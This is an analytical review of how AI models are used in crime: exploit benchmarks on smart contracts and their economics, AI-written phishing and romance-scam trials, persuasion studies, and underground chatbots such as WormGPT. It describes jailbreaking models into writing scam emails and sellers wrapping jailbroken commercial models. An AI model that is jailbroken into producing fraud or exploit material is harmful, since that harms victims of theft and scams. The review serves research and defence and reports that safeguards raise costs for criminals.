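The average run cost $1.22. GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws, or one for every 1,425 contracts, so nearly all the money was spent on contracts where it found nothing. Sonnet 4.5 found flaws worth the same amount, but Xiao and colleagues based their cost figures on GPT-5 because it was cheaper. The profit margin was only 6%, so using a model that found the same flaws but cost 7% more would have lost money. Halving the price would have raised the total profit from $218 to $1,956.

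The result shows that a scan can be profitable, but not that scans are profitable on average. Finding two flaws in one scan is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 flaws per scan, or roughly $450 to $13,000 in revenue at $1,847 per flaw. The costs also exclude labour, and four and a half hours of a programmer's time at $50 an hour would have used up the profit.

Revenue also depends on timing and competition. One of the contracts had held much more money in June, when the same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 instead of about $2,500. An independent volunteer recovered the money from that contract and returned it to its owners before the researchers could arrange a rescue. Four days after the model found the other flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. If rivals had a 50% chance of reaching each flaw first, the expected revenue would fall to $1,847, and the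 scan would lose $1,629.

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. But most of a scan's cost comes from unsuccessful runs, which may not have become cheaper.

### Break-even for attackers and defenders

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, had already worked out how valuable a flaw must be to pay for this kind of search. They assume that an attacker and a defender scan the same contracts with equally good tools, and that each wins the race half the time. If *ρ* is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, *V* is the money at risk in each, and *c* is the cost of a scan, then

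attacker's expected profit per scan = *ρV* / 2 − *c*.

Setting the profit to zero gives a break-even value of 2*c* / *ρ*. If each scan costs $3 (*c*) and one contract in 1,000 is exploitable (*ρ*), the attacker breaks even at $6,000. The defender in this model earns a reward of 10% of the money at risk, so the defender needs $60,000 to break even.

Gervais and Zhou argue that this tenfold difference could make defensive scanning unsustainable. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 reward pays for about 3,300. This comparison applies to outsiders who look for flaws in other people's contracts, hoping for a reward. An owner who scans a contract before launch has no rival to beat and protects the full value, so at the same flaw rate, a $3 scan is worth buying if the contract will hold more than $3,000.

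The $6,000 figure is also a little low because it assumes that one side always succeeds when a flaw exists. In tests on 36 past thefts, o3-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, succeeded in 54% of runs. At that rate, the attacker's break-even value would be about $7,600 to $11,100, depending on how often the two sides miss the same flaws.

Those tests ran six models twice on each theft. The table shows their average costs and success rates. The last two columns give a rough break-even value, assuming that one contract in 1,000 is exploitable and there are no rivals. One includes only the cost of the model, and the other adds the $3 of overhead per contract that Gervais and Zhou use in a more detailed version of their analysis.

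| Model | Cost per run | Success rate | Break-even, model cost only | Break-even with $3 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 54% | $6,600 | $12,200 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 43% | $810 | $7,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 25% | $2,200 | $14,200 |
| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 18% | $170 | $16,700 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.10 | 17% | $600 | $18,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 15% | $200 | $19,800 |

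If the model is the only expense, the two cheapest models break even on much smaller thefts than the others. A run with o3-pro costs about 120 times as much as one with Qwen3 MoE but succeeds only three times as often. Adding $3 of overhead per contract reverses much of the ranking, because every scan becomes fairly expensive and a model's low price no longer makes up for frequent failures.

This explains why Gervais and Zhou found that o3-pro had the widest margin for profit and that cheap models needed flaws to be more common. Their paper is inconsistent about how much more common. In the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash can break even when 0.3% of contracts are exploitable, but in the chart caption, the faster models need well over 1%. Either way, the conclusion depends on the overhead, which an attacker with an efficient automated system might reduce.

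Cheap models are often faster too, but speed made little difference. An average run took 34 minutes with o3-pro and about 6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gervais and Zhou found that half of past flaws had existed for more than 24 days before a thief used them. If scanning began as soon as a flaw appeared, o3-pro would finish in time in 86% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 89%. Starting a week late mattered far more, cutting o3-pro's overall chance of finding a working exploit in time from 47% to 21%.

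### Ten models on 200 thefts

CyberChainBench (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) provides newer and more detailed price comparisons. It uses a collection of 541 past thefts to test whether agents can detect a flaw, exploit it and repair it. For the exploit test, Huang and colleagues used 200 cases and told the agent the type of flaw and which function contained it. They gave it 30 minutes and switched off models' safety filters where they could.

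The score in the table is the average share of the real thief's profit that the agent took, capped at 100% per case. Total cost is the cost per case multiplied by 200.

| Model | Cost per case | Total cost | Simulated takings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | $478 | $57.4 million | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | $890 | $45.5 million | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | $74 | $44.7 million | 36.6% |
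| GLM-5.1 | $0.70 | $140 | $35.0 million | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | $3.27 | $654 | $25.3 million | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.51 | $702 | $24.2 million | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | $2,984 | $10.7 million | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.34 | $68 | $9.2 million | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.54 | $108 | $7.8 million | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $0.11 | $22 | $0.2 million | 3.6% |

Price does not reliably predict skill here. DeepSeek V4 Pro stole almost as much simulated money as Opus 4.7 at a twelfth of the cost, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most expensive model but stole less than a fifth as much as GPT-5.5. Kimi-K2.6 was cheap but stole almost nothing. V4 Pro is one of the largest open-weight models, so its success is not evidence of what small models can do.

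The total stolen again depends heavily on a few contracts that held a lot of money. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same score, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much money. In the full collection, the median theft was $49,000, the average was $2.1 million, and the largest, at $513 million, made up nearly half the total. GPT-5.5's $12.7 million lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore come from very few contracts.

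The scores, which give each theft equal weight, are a better measure of skill.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Medium | 50.5% | 36.9% |
| Hard | 33.2% | 25.8% |

The two models did equally well on easy cases, which should take a person less than half an hour. GPT-5.5 did clearly better on medium cases, which usually require several steps. This fits the pattern in the fraud and network tests, where cheaper models did relatively well on short tasks. But GPT-5.5 did better on medium cases than on easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are unreliable. Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned the labels after seeing a working exploit for each case.

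The gap was wider when the agents had to find the flaw themselves. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 37.5% of flaws and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.6%. Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two Claude models on EVMbench, a benchmark based on professional audits. Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of the flaws and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 found 29.2%. When the task was to exploit flaws, Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher, at 61.1% to 58.3%. These comparisons suggest that a stronger model has a bigger advantage in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

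Two features of CyberChainBench make its comparison between models less certain. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in different agent software, and Peng and colleagues found that switching software alone could change a model's detection score by up to five percentage points. Some models may also have been trained on accounts of the thefts. Huang and colleagues treat any theft from 2025 onwards as too recent to be in the training data, but Cheng and colleagues used 1 January 2026 as the cutoff for a set of models that included Opus 4.7.

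### When the model's price matters

Across the 200 cases, GPT-5.5 cost $404 more to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro and stole $12.7 million more in simulated funds. An attacker who already knew about those flaws would have no reason to choose the cheaper model. In a blind scan, though, the attacker would also pay the higher price for every contract that has no flaw.

The table below shows how this changes the choice of model. In the first two columns of profits, the attacker knows of one flawed contract and pays for one attempt to exploit it. In the last two, the flawed contract is one of 1,000, and the attacker pays to have each model check every contract for a flaw and try to exploit it. That costs $3,690 with GPT-5.5 and $420 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The profits are based on the benchmark's costs and scores, assume that finding and exploiting a flaw are independent, and are rounded to the nearest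 $100.

| Money at risk | Known flaw: GPT-5.5 | Known flaw: DeepSeek | Blind scan: GPT-5.5 | Blind scan: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,400 | $3,700 | −$2,100 | $400 |
| $49,000 | $21,400 | $17,900 | $4,300 | $3,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $437,000 | $366,000 | $160,200 | $82,300 |

When the flaw is known, the better model earns more at every value shown, and its running cost is negligible. In the blind scan, only the cheap model makes a profit at a value of $10,000. The two models make equal profits at about $40,000, and at $1 million GPT-5.5 earns almost twice as much because it misses fewer flaws.

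The real crossover could be well above or below $40,000. Flaws that are easy to find are often easy to exploit too, which would raise both models' chances, and an attacker wouldn't need to attempt an exploit on every contract. The cost per contract might also differ for sound contracts, which the benchmark doesn't include. Whatever the exact figures, a low price matters most when flaws are rare and each is worth little, as in the scan by Xiao and colleagues, where the average was $1,847. At that value, both models in the table would lose money, and GPT-5.5 would lose far more.

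By the same calculation, safeguards on the best closed models could prevent some of the largest thefts if no other models can find the flaws. But someone scanning for small sums would probably prefer a cheap open-weight model anyway.

### From simulated takings to spendable money

A simulator credits the agent with the full amount as soon as the attack works, but a real thief still has to launder the money. Global Ledger reports that $1.97 billion, about half of the money stolen in 2025, was still unspent. Some thieves may just be waiting, but stolen funds are worth less than their market price.

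Many criminals pay others to launder their money. Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. A 6% fee would have eliminated the profit from GPT-5's scan of 2,849 contracts. Even a 50% fee would leave $28.7 million of GPT-5.5's takings on CyberChainBench, so laundering costs, like the price of the model, matter mainly for small thefts.

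Attackers may also have to compete with automated programs, some of which watch for attacks and try to take the money first. *BACKRUNNER* (2024) found that such programs intercepted 18 of the attacks it examined and rescued less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the total. In a test attack staged for the study, at least six programs competed to intercept it. The fraction rescued was small, but none of the benchmarks includes this kind of competition.

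If AI is making small thefts worthwhile, the number of thefts should rise faster than the amount stolen. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Immunefi counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, a record for any six months, with losses of about $972 million. Losses from attacks on blockchain financial services were 74% below their 2022 peak. These figures fit the prediction, but they don't show that AI is the cause, because better reporting of small thefts or stronger security at the largest services could produce the same pattern.

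The evidence of AI use is more specific for some of the largest thefts. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) describes two attacks in April that together took almost $600 million. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, believes the attackers used AI to choose targets and design the exploits. Many experts link the attacks to North Korea. Even the $2,984 that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost across 200 cases would be a trivial expense for a group that steals on that scale.

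## Phishing and scams: labour saved and money taken

Phishing and scams are harder to test than attacks on smart contracts, which researchers can run on a copy of the contract to measure how much money they would take. Testing deception requires people who might be deceived, and no ethics board would let researchers keep the participants' money. Trials therefore count something harmless, such as clicks on a link, and researchers estimate the income from that.

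### Tailored emails in 2024

Phishing means sending messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors each message to its recipient, which used to take a lot of time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI could do this work. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their affiliation and field. A tool using GPT-4o searched the web for more about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email.

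The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. The table shows what share of each group clicked the link and how much Heiding and colleagues estimated an offender would earn per hour.

| Type of email | Clicked | Working time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
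| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $36.50 |
| Written by AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |

The click rates come from the experiment, but the profits depend heavily on assumptions. They assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, that the average payment is $136, and that the offender could otherwise earn $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia. For an email written by AI alone, the expected income is

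0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72.

Computing and sending cost 5 cents, and a minute of the offender's time costs 9 cents, which leaves $1.58.

The weakest assumption is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for fraud, so they used one from legitimate marketing. Hourly profit ranges from $17.90 at their lowest value, 0.6%, to $338.60 at their highest, 7.9%. These profits exclude the time needed to turn a click into money and the estimated $16,120 cost of building the tool. To recover that cost, an offender would have to email about 10,200 people in the middle case and about 54,100 in the lowest case.

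The comparison with human experts probably overstates how much labour AI saves. The experts wrote one email and sent it to their whole group, but the estimate counts half an hour of work for every recipient, which is roughly how long the researchers took to research and write individual emails by hand in a separate exercise. If that half hour is instead spread over 25 recipients, it comes to 1.2 minutes each, and the experts would make about $81 an hour instead of losing $2. Heiding and colleagues point out that a single email would work less well on a large and varied audience, so AI may well save a lot of labour with such an audience. But nobody in the trial received an email written individually by a human, so the trial can't show how AI compares with that approach.

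The equal click rates are uncertain too. The groups were so small that the true click rate could be as much as 28 percentage points higher for either the AI or the experts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the results are dated, but the arithmetic still shows how much a better model would have to raise the click rate to justify a higher price. In the middle case, an extra percentage point of clicks is worth 3.2 cents per email. A model that cost 40 cents per email instead of 4 would have to raise the click rate by more than 11 points to pay for itself. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. If the average payment were $13,600 instead of $136, a gain of about a tenth of a point would cover the extra cost.

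Human checking also cost more than it was worth. Emails checked by a person had a click rate about two percentage points higher, which was worth 7 cents per email, but the extra work cost 31 cents per email even at Russian wages.

### Older volunteers in 2025

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older people in California. They first made 40 requests to each of six models to see whether they would write scam messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. The other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of request.

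The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but the link led to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost money or a password.

| Source of the emails | Sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 |
| Grok (xAI) | 83 | 3 |
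| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 33 | 0 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 22 | 1 |

(The numbers sent add up to 269, one more than the total that the paper gives.)

These results don't justify ranking the models. DeepSeek's 40 emails got no clicks, but its true click rate could still be as high as 9%, the rate Meta's emails achieved. The emails also used different templates, so the story in an email may have mattered more than the model that wrote it. Because no volunteer received a human-written phishing email, the study can't show whether AI made the deception more effective.

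At a click rate of 4.5%, the 2024 estimate would show no profit, because under the middle assumptions each email would both cost and bring in 14 cents. But that cost is for an email researched and written for one person. Heiding and Lermen used templates, which an offender could send to thousands of people for little more than the sending cost. General emails can therefore be profitable even when few people click, while tailored ones need a high click rate or a larger payment.

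Some researchers avoid sending test emails to real targets. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails instead, because testing targeted people directly would raise serious ethical concerns. One group rated three AI-written spear-phishing emails, and another rated three real ones from a database of attacks. Each group also rated two harmless emails. Such ratings can show how suspicious an email looks, but someone who finds it plausible in a survey may still not click on it.

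### A week of conversation

Romance scams take far more labour than phishing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers and survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and won their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages, but none described a scam that ran without people.

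The same project included the trial in which 46% of participants complied with an AI's request and 18% with a human's. The 22 people who completed it each texted an AI and a human for seven days, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people did so for the AI and four for the human.

The AI probably built more trust than the human partners did, since participants gave it higher trust scores and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial skipped the stage at which most real targets stop replying.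 It also asked participants to install a free app, which is a much smaller step than sending someone their savings.

Insiders said that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. A rough calculation shows how this could be true. If the AI sends 50 messages a day for a week and reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation before each one, it reads 1.75 million tokens per victim. That would cost $5.25 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trial's main conversation model, at $3 per million tokens, or 39 cents with DeepSeek's V4-Flash at its September price. Replacing a worker who handles 30 victims could then cost about $158 a week with Claude or $12 with V4-Flash, before the cost of output tokens and of the software around the model. A gang that pays its workers almost nothing might not save money with Claude, but probably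 would with V4-Flash.

However, the cheaper model is the better choice only if it brings in nearly as much money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a typical loss is $10,000, the more expensive model only has to raise the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points to pay for itself. The gangs also don't seem to choose on price alone. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models, which are often the cheapest, because they feared government surveillance.

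### Whether larger models are more persuasive

The romance trial didn't compare larger and smaller models. The simulated marketplace fraud in *I Do Intend to Deliver* included models of different sizes, but size made little visible difference. The sellers asked for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it in advance. Qwen3.8-27b, which has about 27 billion parameters, got a payment in 89 of 120 conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro got payments in 90. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got them in 104 and Claude Opus 5.5 in only 25, largely because Claude agreed to let buyers pay on delivery.

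Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 2.5 cents per payment, so the price of the model would hardly affect the profit on a $70 fraud. But each model also played its own buyers, so a high score may just mean that the model is easily persuaded to pay.

The best evidence on model size comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models tried to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

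A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same later training, the gain was 1.83 points. This controlled comparison, of a kind that studies of fraud have lacked, shows that larger models are more persuasive when later training is the same.

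But later training can matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The study estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. It found no reliable effect of size among commercial models, whose later training varies.

They also tested training models specifically to persuade. In one method, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg describes this as evidence that very small models can be fine-tuned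 to match huge commercial ones.

The small model was less self-sufficient than that description suggests, because the second model, which chose the replies, was a version of GPT-4o. Training the open models directly on successful conversations produced no significant gain. Someone with only a home computer could run the 8-billion-parameter model but not the whole system that matched GPT-4o. Matching GPT-4o would also require generating at least 12 times as much text.

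None of this research tested fraud. People can change their view of a policy without losing anything, but a fraud victim has to send money. The most effective strategy in the political study was to supply a lot of facts, which would be less useful in a romance scam. Information about the person added less than half a point. In the 2024 phishing trial, by contrast, about 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction said personal details had made them trust the email. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that research on AI persuasion has mostly covered public policy, with participants from the US and UK.

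The gain of 1.59 points in opinion may also be a poor guide to how much more often a larger model would get people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. In the second of its two studies, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In the first, people gave an average of 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation across 15 combinations was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

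If the gain did carry over to fraud, its value would depend on the size of the loss. On the middle assumptions of the 2024 phishing estimate, a 1.59-point rise in the click rate would be worth 5 cents per email, and the extra computing for a larger model could easily cost that much. In a romance scam with a $10,000 loss, the same rise in the success rate would be worth $159 per target. The operator would still have to find people willing to talk, and the UK AI Security Institute cautions that it is unclear how many would hold such long conversations outside a paid survey.

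### AI tools and the income of crypto scams

The blockchain provides some evidence about real scams, because it records payments from victims to fraudsters and from fraudsters to their suppliers. In January 2026, Jacqueline Burns Koven, the head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, presented an analysis of these records to a US Senate committee. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compares scams that had paid AI vendors on the blockchain with scams that had no visible payments to them.

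| | Linked to AI vendors | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

These figures are revenue, before wages, laundering, advertising and the tools themselves are paid for. If the operations linked to AI vendors kept 20% of their revenue and the others kept 90%, both would make a profit of about $640,000. Even so, PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that Chainalysis's own blog post called AI-enabled scams 4.5 times more "profitable". INTERPOL (2026) also states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The matching number suggests that INTERPOL's figure comes from Chainalysis, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

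The figures also don't show that AI caused the difference. A large gang has more victims and more money to spend on tools, so it is more likely to buy AI whether or not AI helps. Suppose large gangs make $4 million each, small gangs make $500,000 each, and AI changes neither amount. The averages would still match those in the table if about 77% of the AI buyers were large gangs, compared with about 6% of the others. A busy operation also leaves more transactions for Chainalysis to examine, which makes a link to a vendor easier to find.

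The testimony also reports that scams using phishing kits, which are ready-made tools for setting up fake websites, were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams. For scams that bought social media accounts in bulk, the figure was 238. A batch of accounts is unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 238. Professional gangs probably buy AI, phishing kits and accounts, while amateurs buy few of them, so the differences in income may reflect who is buying. If the comparisons did show cause and effect, AI would be by far the least useful of the three purchases.

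The comparison could also understate any income gain from AI, because the group with no visible link may include scams that use it. Burns Koven says that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which the blockchain doesn't record. The scam workers who used ChatGPT on consumer accounts could therefore be in that group.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets the figures as the same operation reaching more people and persuading more of them. The figures offer some support for a link between AI and reach, but little for a link between AI and persuasion. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for scams linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others. This check is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it gives no sign that victims of the AI-linked scams sent larger payments. The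 figures also don't include how many people each scam contacted, so the share it persuaded is unknown.

Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tracing data and software to banks, businesses and governments, and the testimony recommends using more technology to prevent scams. This doesn't make the transaction data wrong, but it is a reason for outside researchers to repeat the analysis. Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, reports the much-quoted total for crypto scams in 2025 as a record $17 billion stolen. According to the testimony, however, Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion and expected to pass $17 billion as it found more scams.

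Blockchain payments are dated, so Chainalysis could run a better test by comparing each operation's daily revenue before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. It could then compare the change with that at similar operations that hadn't yet paid one. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that language models were responsible, because the vendors also sell face-swapping and deepfake software. To learn whether larger models bring in more money, researchers would need to know which model each operation used, which they can't tell from a payment to a vendor.

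## The criminal market for AI tools

A fraudster or hacker who wants a model's help can use an ordinary commercial one, download an open-weight one, or pay a criminal seller for a chatbot that supposedly never refuses. Sellers began advertising such chatbots in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The sellers' products and prices, and reports of real attacks, provide a partial check on the trials and benchmarks, which mostly measure what a model could do for a criminal.

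### Underground chatbots in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of them advertised AI services, representing 14 different products. The study's headline total of 212 combines these 14 with 198 chatbots that people had set up on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 products, two as free samples and seven by buying them. They also paid for three others, including WormGPT, the most famous, but never received access. Other WormGPT customers complained of the same thing on forums.

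Most of the products were someone else's model sold under a new name. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of them, and six used OpenAI models. Some sellers had added a jailbreak, while others used older OpenAI models that rarely refused. These sellers depended on OpenAI, which didn't want them as customers, and three of the services stopped working when it retired two old models in January 2024.

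The table shows how the seven services responded to requests for malicious code. Code that compiles is free of basic errors, but it may not do what the user wanted.

| Service | Price | Model | Answers containing code | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 78% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 100% | 65% |
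| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 100% | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 89% | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 35% | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Llama 2, uncensored | 90% | 21% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 14% | 5% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost nearly twice as much as EscapeGPT and ran on the same model, but produced a third as much code that compiled. The main reason is that BadGPT usually gave no code, presumably because GPT-3.5 often refused. A low refusal rate did not guarantee quality either. FreedomGPT's open-weight model nearly always wrote code, but less than a quarter of that code compiled, compared with 86% for EscapeGPT.

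Lin and colleagues asked the nine services to write exploits for two known flaws and got 50. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked. Eight only printed a description of the flaw.

The phishing emails were no better. The 83 people surveyed recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of those that predated GPT-3.5. They were suspicious readers who also mistook more than a third of the harmless emails for phishing, but that applies equally to both kinds of phishing email.

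Lin and colleagues describe criminal AI services as cheaper than conventional malware, comparing fees of $5 to $199 with a computer worm that sold for $399. But two months of the most expensive service cost $398, almost as much as the worm, which was a finished product.

They also estimated one seller's income. Two cryptocurrency wallets belonging to WormGPT received 84 payments in under two months, which the study values at $28,325 and calls "staggering". That would be modest for a product with so much press coverage, and the true figure may be lower. The study reports receipts of 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which were worth about $11,000 at that summer's exchange rates, so either the coin amounts or the dollar amounts must be wrong.

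### What $50 a month buys

The original WormGPT closed in 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. Information Security Buzz describes later versions that ran on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. One of them, which appeared in October 2024, had about 7,500 subscribers.

WormGPT 4 went on sale around the end of September 2025. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access with the source code. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. They weren't necessarily customers, but if all of them had paid the monthly fee, the seller would have taken in $28,550 a month. The low price of permanent access, less than five monthly payments, suggests that the seller didn't expect many customers to stay.

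The seller of WormGPT 4 advertises "an AI without boundaries" and won't say which model it runs on. Unit 42's tests support a smaller claim. WormGPT 4 wrote a threatening ransom note and a script that encrypts PDF files, and Unit 42 calls the script "functional" and "rudimentary". Unit 42 concludes that such tools let novices launch attacks that used to require a knowledgeable hacker. But it didn't compare WormGPT 4 with a mainstream model or with ready-made malware, and a script that encrypts files is useful only to someone who has already broken into a computer. Unit 42 also describes a free rival whose creator reported more than 500 registered users, so a beginner may not need to spend even $50.

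The $50 monthly fee is hardly a barrier. One payment of $136, the average that Heiding and colleagues assumed for phishing, would cover more than two months. At V4-Flash's price, $50 would pay for the text of six of the largest email campaigns that Puri simulated. Buyers of a criminal chatbot pay for convenience and the promise of no refusals, and the tests of 2023 give reason to doubt that promise.

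Offenders also buy access to mainstream models. ZeroFox, a security company, saw the trade in criminal chatbots and stolen AI credentials grow rapidly in the first half of 2026. Some sellers defraud their customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

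### Why AI may have changed crime so little

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that the common picture of AI-driven crime, in which chatbots turn beginners into capable hackers, misrepresents how cybercrime works. Since the 2000s, people who can write criminal tools have found it more profitable to rent them out, with customer support, than to sell them. Their customers need little technical skill because ready-made scripts, website templates and networks of infected computers are already available. Most offenders therefore don't need a model to write code for them.

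The harder parts of the business are administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out, all while police and internet companies try to interfere. Hughes and colleagues treat criminal groups as small technology start-ups with these problems, and use two bodies of theory to explain how such groups adopt new tools.

According to innovation theory, new technology spreads slowly and unevenly because users have to adapt it to their own work, and many of their experiments fail. In evolutionary economics, competition selects among these experiments, and Hughes and colleagues think this selection is much harsher for criminals. A criminal start-up has no outside investors and no legal protection from rivals. Its founders may go to prison, and skilled programmers can earn good money legally. A new method that survives eventually saturates its market, as more offenders compete for the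 same victims.

The title refers to two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", a name taken from an anime series, anyone can buy AI agents that do the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots help more people get started and save experienced offenders some time, but the business stays much the same. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even "vibercrime" may overstate how much had changed by the end of 2025.

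The evidence comes from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads about AI that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

They found plenty of excitement about criminal chatbots but no significant sign that beginners were succeeding with them. People mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future or complained that the code didn't work. The developers of one product, which ran on an open model with 6 billion parameters, eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Experienced programmers found mainstream models useful, mainly for ordinary coding help they would otherwise have looked up online. Beginners preferred ready-made scripts, which they could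 use without spotting a model's mistakes.

Refusals also hindered criminals' use of AI. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some ran open-weight models on their own computers instead, but these were slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, regard this as compelling evidence that safeguards help, because even a barrier that people can get around raises costs for a business that depends on volume.

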